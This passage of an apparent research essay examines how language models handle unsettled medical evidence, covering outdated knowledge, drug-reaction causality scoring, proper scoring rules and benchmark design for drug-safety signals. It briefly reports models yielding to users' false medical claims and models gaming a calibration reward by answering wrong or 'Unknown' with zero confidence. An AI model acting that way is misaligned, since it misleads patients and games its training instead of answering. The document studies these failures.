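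A model asked what some studies found can reasonably report their findings, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where faithfulness to a source should end. But a useful answer would at least add that the result is hard to believe. In Bayesian terms, the models used the evidence and ignored the prior. Suppose the chance that a toaster treats high blood pressure is one in a million, and a favourable trial is 20 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The trial raises the chance to only about 1 in 50,000, so an error or a fabricated article is a much better explanation.

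Published false reports are harder to spot than a trial of a toaster or mustard gas, so a model that accepts such a trial is unlikely to question them. Wakefield's case series, for example, described real symptoms and a theory that sounded plausible, and *The Lancet* did not retract it for 12 years.

### Remembering outdated conclusions

Medical conclusions change often enough that old training data can make a model's answers outdated. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed on 512 of them, or a third. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs might reduce the risk, perhaps only slightly. Reviewers may be more likely to update a review when important new studies appear,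 so the share for all medical questions could be lower.

The 512 questions form a test called MedChangeQA. Vladika and colleagues gave them to eight models released between 2023 and January 2025, without any documents, and asked for an answer of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Between 32% and 41% of the models' answers matched the old verdict, which the researchers interpret as reliance on outdated knowledge.

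That interpretation goes too far, because someone guessing at random among three answers would match the old verdict a third of the time. A model's answering habits could also make it look current or outdated:

| Answer given to every question | Matches the old verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 30% | 43% |
| "Refuted" | 24% | 26% |
| "Not enough information" | 46% | 31% |

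Llama 3.3 did better on the latest verdicts and Qwen 2.5 on the old ones, but a tendency to favor one label might explain both results. A model that usually outputs "supported" will seem up to date, and one that usually outputs "not enough information" will seem outdated, even if neither has any information from the reviews.

MedRevQA, the larger set from which the 512 questions come, provides better evidence that models are more accurate on older findings. It contains 16,501 questions from reviews published between 2000 and early 2024. The models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found that older reviews, which websites and later papers have had more time to repeat, generally appeared in it more often. This suggests that a model could repeat an old conclusion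 even if its training data included the new one. Adding the first result of a literature search to the prompt improved the answers.

### Reconstructing what was known at a date

Users sometimes need to know what doctors used to recommend. A patient might ask whether a doctor's advice in 2021 was reasonable, which depends on what the doctor could have known then. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give both current and older recommendations, using 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The models answered once according to the current guideline and once according to the older one, which the question identified by year.

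The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the older guidance as on the current guidance. Most of them were small, but the test included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Guan and colleagues also tested these two with ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model search medical sources.

| Model and search system | Correct on current guidance | Correct on older guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78% | 27% |
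| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79% | 30% |
| GPT-5 alone | 80% | 38% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85% | 52% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 77% | 44% |

Guessing among the four recommendations would give 25%, so GPT-4.1's score shows very little knowledge of the older guidelines. Searching improved GPT-5's score substantially, from 38% to 52%, though Guan and colleagues describe the benefit as limited. In one failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline but still answered incorrectly, which they attribute to conflicting information from a web search.

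They also asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. An ideal model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one when the guideline changed. GPT-5 did so for about 4% of the guidelines, and its answers for 78% followed no consistent pattern. This test may be too strict, because each guideline required 54 answers. If one wrong answer breaks the pattern, a model that is right 95% of the time would pass for only 6% of the guidelines.

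This weakness matters when testing whether a model would have judged an early signal well. Suppose researchers ask a model about 100 past signals, half of which later studies confirmed, and tell it to answer as if it were still the date of the first reports. If the model remembers how 60 of them turned out and guesses the rest, it will get about 80 right without judging any evidence. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that models don't reliably ignore later knowledge when told to. Restricting a model's searches to old documents would not remove what it learned in training.

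### Judging a single patient's report

Deciding whether a drug caused one patient's reaction requires different skills from weighing studies. The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, so software that could help assess them would be useful. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, used GPT-5.2 to apply the Naranjo scale to 723 of these reports. They compared its scores with those agreed on by three pharmacy master's students and a doctor who assesses cases for the drug company Novo Nordisk.

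*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system of four AI agents that judges whether a drug caused a reported event. One agent searched the literature, another checked drug labels, a third looked for objective evidence and the last weighed the case as a whole. MARCA ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 and assessed 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports.

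Simple agreement can mislead when most answers are the same, so both studies also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| What the assessor judged | GPT-5.2 and human assessors | MARCA and human assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event followed the drug | 64% (κ = 0.01) | 97% (κ = 0.49) |
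| Whether something else could be the cause | 74% (κ = 0.18) | 85% (κ = 0.27) |
| Whether objective evidence confirmed the event | 65% (κ = 0.22) | 97% (κ = 0.92) |
| Final category, from "doubtful" to "definite" | 45% | 79% (κ = 0.59) |

GPT-5.2 agreed with the human assessors on other causes in 74% of cases, but the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Its total scores correlated only 0.08 with the human scores. On timing, the human assessors gave no points in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates. GPT-5.2 often awarded two points anyway, assuming from context that the event had followed the drug. An assistant talking to a patient can avoid this mistake by asking for the dates.

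MARCA's better results came from AI agents working with a junior assessor, who read the agents' explanations and assigned the scores. Apparently the same assessor had also produced the first version of the human scores. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs.

Heckmann and colleagues increased GPT-5.2's agreement with human scores on the final category from 45% to 72% in a sample of 100 reports by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. But they used the human scores to guide the choice of setting for each report. A new report would not come with such scores, so 45% is the more realistic figure for new reports. Generating two answers and keeping the one closer to the human scores could produce a similar gain. If each answer independently had a 45% chance of matching, at least one would match in 1 − 0.55², or 70%, of cases.

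Agreement with people is also a doubtful measure of accuracy. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior drug-safety experts assessed 31 suspected reactions and agreed little more than they would have by chance (kappa 0.05). A model could hardly agree with all of them. Even a model that applied the Naranjo scale perfectly could overlook the rarity that made the first vaccine clots so suspicious.

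### Persistent users and persuasive documents

An assistant also has to cope with users who keep insisting on a false claim. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which many models gave way after one or two objections from the user in a medical conversation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) describes an earlier test, SycEval, in which models went along with false medical claims more often when the claim was part of the first question than when the user raised it later as an objection. An assistant may therefore be more easily misled by a question that begins "Since Ozempic causes blindness" than by a user who argues the point afterwards.

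Documents can sway models as well. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine leading models of the time, including Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, authoritative arguments about 107 controversial issues. One-sided arguments often changed their answers. The issues were matters of opinion, such as whether schools should require uniforms, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake. It would be a mistake for a model to change its answer about the MMR vaccine because it treated three search results from the same campaign as independent evidence.

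*MedPRESS* (2026) measures how many turns of pressure from a patient it takes to change a model's answer, in both open and commercial models. Its scenarios include patients who demand a medicine or ask whether their symptoms are serious. Some versions instruct the model to ignore any "comments, opinions, or corrections" from the user. That might protect an answer based on settled evidence, but it is the wrong approach when evidence is still emerging, because the user's correction might be a new study. A fair test should therefore check how far the model's estimate moved, and penalise both ignoring an informative detail in a patient's story and giving in when the patient merely repeats a claim.

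## Testing and training models on early signals

Training might correct many of these mistakes, but a developer first has to decide what counts as a good answer about an unsettled claim. The developer can score the assistant's probabilities against what researchers later find, which requires suitable scoring rules and a collection of past signals with reliable dates. This is better than two obvious ways of grading answers that would make an assistant worse.

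### What ordinary grading rewards

Suppose a developer collects 100 suspected side effects that no regulator has confirmed yet, 20 of which are real. If graders treat the current official position as the correct answer, an assistant that says "no" every time gets full marks. An assistant that gives each suspicion a 20% chance loses marks on all 100, even though its estimate matches the share that are real. Training on these grades would teach a model to dismiss every early signal, including the real ones.

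Grading on famous successes has the opposite effect. An assistant that believed every report would get full marks on a test made up of thalidomide, AIDS, stomach ulcers and the AstraZeneca clots, but it would be wrong on 80 of the 100 suspected side effects.

OpenAI's HealthBench avoids both of these methods. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Graders compare each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that doctors wrote. A rubric can reward an assistant for admitting uncertainty, which is an improvement on a fixed official answer. But the score depends on what the doctors thought a good answer should contain, and later findings do not affect it. A criterion such as "explains that the evidence is uncertain" also doesn't measure whether the assistant expressed the right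 amount of doubt. An answer that puts a risk at 2% and one that puts it at 20% could both satisfy it, although they can't both be good estimates.

The survey also reports that models were still unreliable at asking users for missing context, which an assistant needs to weigh a patient's story.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. For a signal with a 20% chance of being real, the penalties are:

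| Stated probability | Penalty if the signal is real | Penalty if it is not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty, and this holds for any probability. If the true chance is p and the model states q, then:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

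The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the question, and the model's answer can't reduce it. The term (q − p)² is zero only when the model states p, so the expected penalty is lowest there. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Many reasonable-looking rules lack it. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a model whose estimate is 20% would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for stating 20% and only 0.20 for stating 0%. Training on that rule would push every estimate below 50% down to zero.

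### Rare harms barely affect the Brier score

Many drug harms have a prior probability closer to 1% than 20%. If the chance is 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected penalty of 0.0099, and a forecast of 0% has an expected penalty of 0.0100. The difference of 0.0001 is so small that training would do little to stop a model from ruling out such harms.

The logarithmic score penalises this mistake more heavily. Its penalty is −ln(the probability the model gave to what actually happened), so a model that states 0% for a harm that turns out to be real receives an infinite penalty. In practice developers cap the penalty. The two rules also differ for less extreme mistakes:

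| Mistake | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stating 0.1% when the chance is 1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| Stating 30% when the chance is 20% | 0.01 | 0.026 |

The Brier score penalizes a model less than a hundredth as much for stating a 1% risk as 0.1% as for stating a 20% risk as 30%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about half as much as the second, which better reflects how serious it can be to overlook a rare harm.

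A developer could also give more weight to questions about severe harms, so that a possible cause of blindness counts for more than a possible cause of dry skin. The weight has to depend on the question, not the outcome. If the developer multiplied the penalty by ten whenever the harm turned out to be real, the scoring rule would no longer be proper. A model that estimated a 20% chance of harm would then get its best expected score by reporting 71%.

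Neither remedy removes the need for data. Under the Brier score, stating 1% for a 1% risk scores better on average than stating 0%, but a developer would need about 1,600 such questions before that average advantage was twice its standard error. Multiplying all the scores by the same weight doesn't reduce this number, because it increases the noise as much as the advantage.

### Frontier models on a test of biological evidence

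*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduced EDB-Bio, which tests models on biology problems under a proper scoring rule. It has 96,000 problems for training and 6,000 for testing. Most of the researchers work at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research.

Each problem gives the model a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Some results are closely related, such as the effect of the same drug on other cells, and some are irrelevant. The correct answer comes from a real experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, and its result never appears in the evidence for that problem. The other problems concern which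 genes cancer cells need in order to grow and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

In July 2026 Igoe and colleagues tested two leading models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between a stated probability and how often hypotheses given that probability were true.

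| Forecaster | Brier score | Chance of ranking a true hypothesis above a false one | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.297 | 70% | 27 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 74% | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 24 points |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | 3 points |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | 3 points |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 7 points |

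The leading models could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than those of a forecaster who ignored the evidence. The models' probabilities were generally too low.

The artificial balance of the test probably explains part of this. In the raw data, only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene dependency tests were positive. A forecaster who knew this and always said 10% would score about 0.09 on the raw data but 0.41 on the balanced test. Low probabilities might therefore reflect sensible expectations about biology that were wrong for EDB-Bio. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly but the ranking of hypotheses got worse, so the balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

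### Updates larger than the evidence justified

Because the results appear one at a time, the researchers could also measure how much each one changed a model's log odds and compare those changes with how often the hypotheses later proved true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they were too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. When that model treated a result as having a likelihood ratio of 20, the outcomes justified a ratio of only 20^0.13, or about 1.5. The leading models overreacted less. In a conversation about an early signal, a model that overreacts this way would give each new case report far too much weight, even if its opening estimate was too low.

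The slopes probably make overreaction look somewhat worse than it is, because a language model can give slightly different probabilities when it answers the same question twice. The Ibis0 classifier always gives the same answer to the same evidence, but its slope was still only 0.41. It had the best Brier score of all the models, so good forecasts overall do not guarantee sensible reactions to individual results. Ibis0 without reasoning had the slope closest to 1, at 0.89, but this excludes the 68% of results after which it did not change its estimate.

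### What training taught the models

Two versions of Ibis0 learned by stating probabilities and receiving a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty. The classifier, which outputs a number instead of text, learned from a version of the logarithmic score. All three beat the 50% forecaster in every field. Reasoning before answering did not help once the models were trained, which suggests that this kind of judgement may depend more on experience with similar cases than on long deliberation.

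Igoe and colleagues then trained the classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third. The table gives its Brier scores.

| Field left out of training | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two fields | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on genes | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

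Training on other fields improved the scores, almost entirely through better calibration. The models kept 58% to 86% of the calibration gains and at most 10% of the gains in separating true hypotheses from false ones. They learned how high their probabilities should be in general, but little about which hypotheses in the new field deserved the higher ones. Some of the calibration gains may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field. A developer who trains a model on drug signals therefore can't assume that it will also recognise the start of an epidemic.

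The test had another leak. For 53% of the test problems about genetic variants, the result that decided the answer had appeared as evidence in at least one training problem. Removing these problems changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the leak does not explain the improvement.

Igoe and colleagues also used the models to choose which experiment to look at next, much as an assistant should name the finding that would change its answer. A system that calculated each experiment's expected benefit from Ibis0's probabilities gained about 2.5 times as much information from its first choice as the best model that picked an experiment directly. However, the researchers also used the Ibis0 classifier to measure the information, which favours that system. When they measured how quickly belief moved towards the truth, its advantage over Claude Opus 5 was slight.

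### Rewarding confidence without rewarding surrender

Other researchers have used proper scoring rules to train models on questions with known answers. Standard training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q as well and subtracted the Brier penalty:

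reward = C − (q − C)², where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. On questions that required combining several documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 with standard training to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after standard training. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the same two rewards and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

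In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on trivia questions using a capped logarithmic score. The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.02 on trivia questions, and from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions it had not been trained on. This is encouraging, but exam questions have settled answers. The model also stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so an assistant using this scale would have to report a 1% risk as either 0% or 10%.

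A model rewarded only for accurate confidence can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in small models trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone. The models got almost every question wrong, and one sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

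Adding a reward for correct answers prevents this only if the reward is large enough. Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty in Damani's formula, which makes the expected reward p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better to give up. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Questions about early signals are usually hard, so an assistant trained with such a reward might learn to avoid them.

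The simplest way to keep a model from substituting an easier claim that it knows to be false is to have the developer choose the claim, for example by asking "What is the probability that semaglutide causes NAION?" Igoe and colleagues set their problems this way, and the Brier score alone worked well.

### A dated collection of drug signals

A similar test for drug safety needs past signals and the dates when regulators accepted them. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) compiled such dates in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, using the official product information for 1,513 medicines with EU-wide approval. They used a language model to extract side effects from 17,763 versions of these documents, published between 1995 and 2025, and found 125,026 pairs of a drug and an adverse event. Medicines that are still authorised account for 110,823 of these pairs,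 and regulators added 28,289 of those after the drug's approval.

Kefala and colleagues argue that tests of early detection should use only data from before a regulator confirmed the side effect. Doctors look for side effects that are already on the label, so later evidence would make the test too easy.

Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with American labels in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*. They analysed reports to the FDA about 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016, and checked which side effects a standard disproportionality analysis and a new method flagged before the labels listed them. The standard analysis caught 50% of the 2,337 side effects added to the labels. The new method, which also uses reports of medically similar events, caught 57%, on average five months earlier.

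The new method also raised more false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged about 32% of the events that did not reach the label, compared with 25% for the standard method. The likelihood ratio of an alert was about 1.8 for the new method and 2.0 for the standard one. Khouri and colleagues' test on established side effects gave a ratio of about 9. Some of the false alarms may be real side effects that regulators had not yet recognised, but the contrast suggests how much a test can overstate a method's performance when it includes evidence from after the discovery.

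The researchers checked the European dataset's extracted side effects by hand only for the latest version of each document, and the most common error was a missed side effect. If the software missed a side effect in the original document but found it in a later version, the dataset would wrongly show a new discovery. Missing 2% of the original side effects would create about 1,700 false discoveries, or 6% of the 28,289. People would therefore have to check the earlier documents for every signal in the test.

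### The frozen evidence file

For each signal, researchers could assemble a file of everything that was public on a chosen date and nothing later. It would contain:

- the published case reports, with the details of each patient
- the number of reports in public databases and the dates of any news coverage
- estimates of how many people had taken the drug and of the background rate
- the size and length of the relevant trials, and whether they looked for the event
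- what regulators had said by then

The file should be frozen soon after the first public report, because the date of the label change is too late. Kefala and colleagues point out that regulators may identify a signal several months before they finish updating the label. A file frozen the day before the update could include a committee's recommendation to make it, and the model would only have to repeat that recommendation. A second version, frozen a year after the first, would show whether the model changed its estimate by a sensible amount.

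The European dataset contains only side effects that regulators accepted, so a test based on it alone would reward a model for believing every signal. Refuted signals have to come from elsewhere. Older collections include negative examples, such as the 234 in the set that Khouri and colleagues used, but many of these may be pairs of drugs and side effects that nobody ever suspected were linked. A model could recognise those by their lack of case reports. Better examples are suspicions that regulators investigated and good studies then contradicted, such as the suspicion that semaglutide causes suicidal thoughts.

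The test should also include unresolved signals. Researchers can't yet score a model's probability estimates for these, but they can check whether the model responds properly to the evidence. They could give it two versions of the same file, with a background rate of 1 in 10 million in one and 1 in 10,000 in the other. A model that gives the same estimate for both has ignored the background rate, which is the most important number in the file.

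### Scoring advice and wording

An accurate probability estimate can still lead to bad advice. Before the test, doctors and patients could agree on how much harm each piece of advice would do if the suspicion were true, and how much if it were false. The numbers below are invented for a drug that might damage a patient's sight.

| Advice | Harm if the drug is to blame | Harm if it is not |
|---|---|---|
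| Say nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Describe the warning signs | 40 | 1 |
| Stop the drug | 20 | 30 |

With these numbers, describing the warning signs is the best advice when the probability is between about 2% and 59%. At 10%, describing them has an expected harm of 4.9, compared with 10 for saying nothing and 29 for stopping the drug. Graders can use the table to check whether a model's advice fits its own stated probability, even for signals that remain unresolved. Once the outcome is known, they can add up the harm the advice would have caused.

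Wording needs a separate score, because a model could give graders a good probability and the patient a misleading answer. Researchers could remove the number from the answer, show the rest to members of the public and ask how likely they think the harm is. If the model's estimate was 15% and most readers guessed 1%, the wording was too reassuring. Cummings's respondents drew sensible conclusions when the text described how thoroughly people had searched, so a large gap would probably be due to the wording rather than the readers. Graders should also check whether the answer uses "no evidence" without explaining which meaning applies.

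### Models that already know the outcome

A model tested on past signals may have learned during training how they turned out. Guan and colleagues' experiments with old guidelines suggest that telling a model to ignore later knowledge is unreliable. Hiding the drug's name helps only a little, because the other details can still identify it. For example, a description of clots with low platelets after an adenovirus vaccine identifies the AstraZeneca case.

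Researchers can measure how much a model relies on something other than the evidence by asking it for a probability before it sees the file. If one signal in five is real, always answering 20% gives a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A model that scores much lower than that without evidence could be drawing on memory of the outcomes or on legitimate knowledge of pharmacology. To distinguish the two, researchers could compare the model's scores on signals that regulators resolved before the end of its training data with its scores on signals resolved afterwards. Much better scores on the older signals would point to memory.

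The main score should therefore come from signals resolved after the training data ended. Older signals are still useful if researchers alter them. For example, they could rewrite the file on a confirmed side effect so that all the patients were also taking another drug known to cause it. A model that relies on the file would then lower its estimate, while one that relies on the memorized outcome would stay confident. Training and test signals should also involve different drugs, to avoid the kind of overlap that affected EDB-Bio.

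### A label change is not proof

Regulators sometimes list an event as a precaution and sometimes overlook a real one. If 20% of signals are real, and regulators list 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others, they will list 26% of all signals. A model trained to predict their decisions would therefore learn to output 26% instead of 20%. It would also learn regulators' habits, including any tendency to act faster on drugs that are in the news.

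Tests should ask the model separately whether the product information will list the event by a certain date and whether the drug causes the event or raises its rate by a stated amount. Anyone can check the first answer. For a smaller set of signals, a panel of specialists could answer the second question from later large studies, without knowing what the regulators decided or what the model predicted. If the panel remained unsure, it could give a probability instead of a yes or no, and graders could score the model against that. The two questions need separate answers because a warning can cover drugs with very different levels of evidence. For example, the FDA's warning about NAION is on every GLP-1 drug, but the evidence is much weaker for some of them than for semaglutide.

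### The bias from untested signals

Leaving out unresolved signals would distort the test, because researchers don't choose which signals to study at random. If 20% of signals are real, and researchers properly test half of the real ones and a tenth of the others, a model trained on the results would learn that 56% of signals are real.

A developer who knows what share of signals are real can easily correct a model's estimates. A model trained on balanced data, like EDB-Bio's, starts from odds of 1 to 1. If only 10% of signals are real in practice, the odds should start at 1 to 9, so the developer divides the odds of every estimate by 9. An estimate of 70% then becomes about 21%.

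Nobody knows what share of drug signals turn out to be real. In Loke's group's review of 63 case reports, it could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%. The best way to estimate it is to pick unresolved signals at random and test them in large collections of health records. If the true share were 20%, testing 100 signals would give an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This would be expensive, and some drugs have too few users for a useful study. But the results would also help patients, and every later test of AI models could use them.

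### Hedging, and forecasts on open signals

This kind of training could also teach a model to give every signal the same cautious estimate. If 20% of signals are real, a model that always estimates 20% is perfectly calibrated but gives users no information about their particular drug. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that such a model can score well on common measures of calibration.

The Brier score rewards a model for separating likely signals from unlikely ones. If a model can sort the signals into two equal groups, one with a 35% chance of being real and one with a 5% chance, its expected penalty is 0.1375, compared with 0.16 for a model that always says 20%. Graders should report this improvement and how often the model ranks real signals above false ones. They would need about 100 resolved signals for an improvement of this size to be twice its standard error. The scores for advice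 and wording also discourage hedging, because a model that recommends the same precautions for every drug would lose points on both.

The most convincing test would use signals whose outcome nobody knows yet. Developers could record a model's forecasts today, with the evidence file and the exact question, and an independent organisation could keep them until the outcomes are known. The model might forecast whether the European Union will list NAION as a side effect of tirzepatide by the end of 2028, or whether the first large study to measure symptoms beforehand will find that heavy chatbot use at least doubles the rate of psychosis.

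With live forecasts, the outcome cannot leak to the model because it is not yet known, but developers have to wait to score the forecasts. Questions about label changes would produce results fairly quickly, since European regulators have added an average of more than 900 side effects a year to the medicines in the dataset. Questions about causation may take five years or more to resolve, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. The forecasts would still show whether a training method works, as long as the developer also recorded forecasts from a version of the same model without that training.
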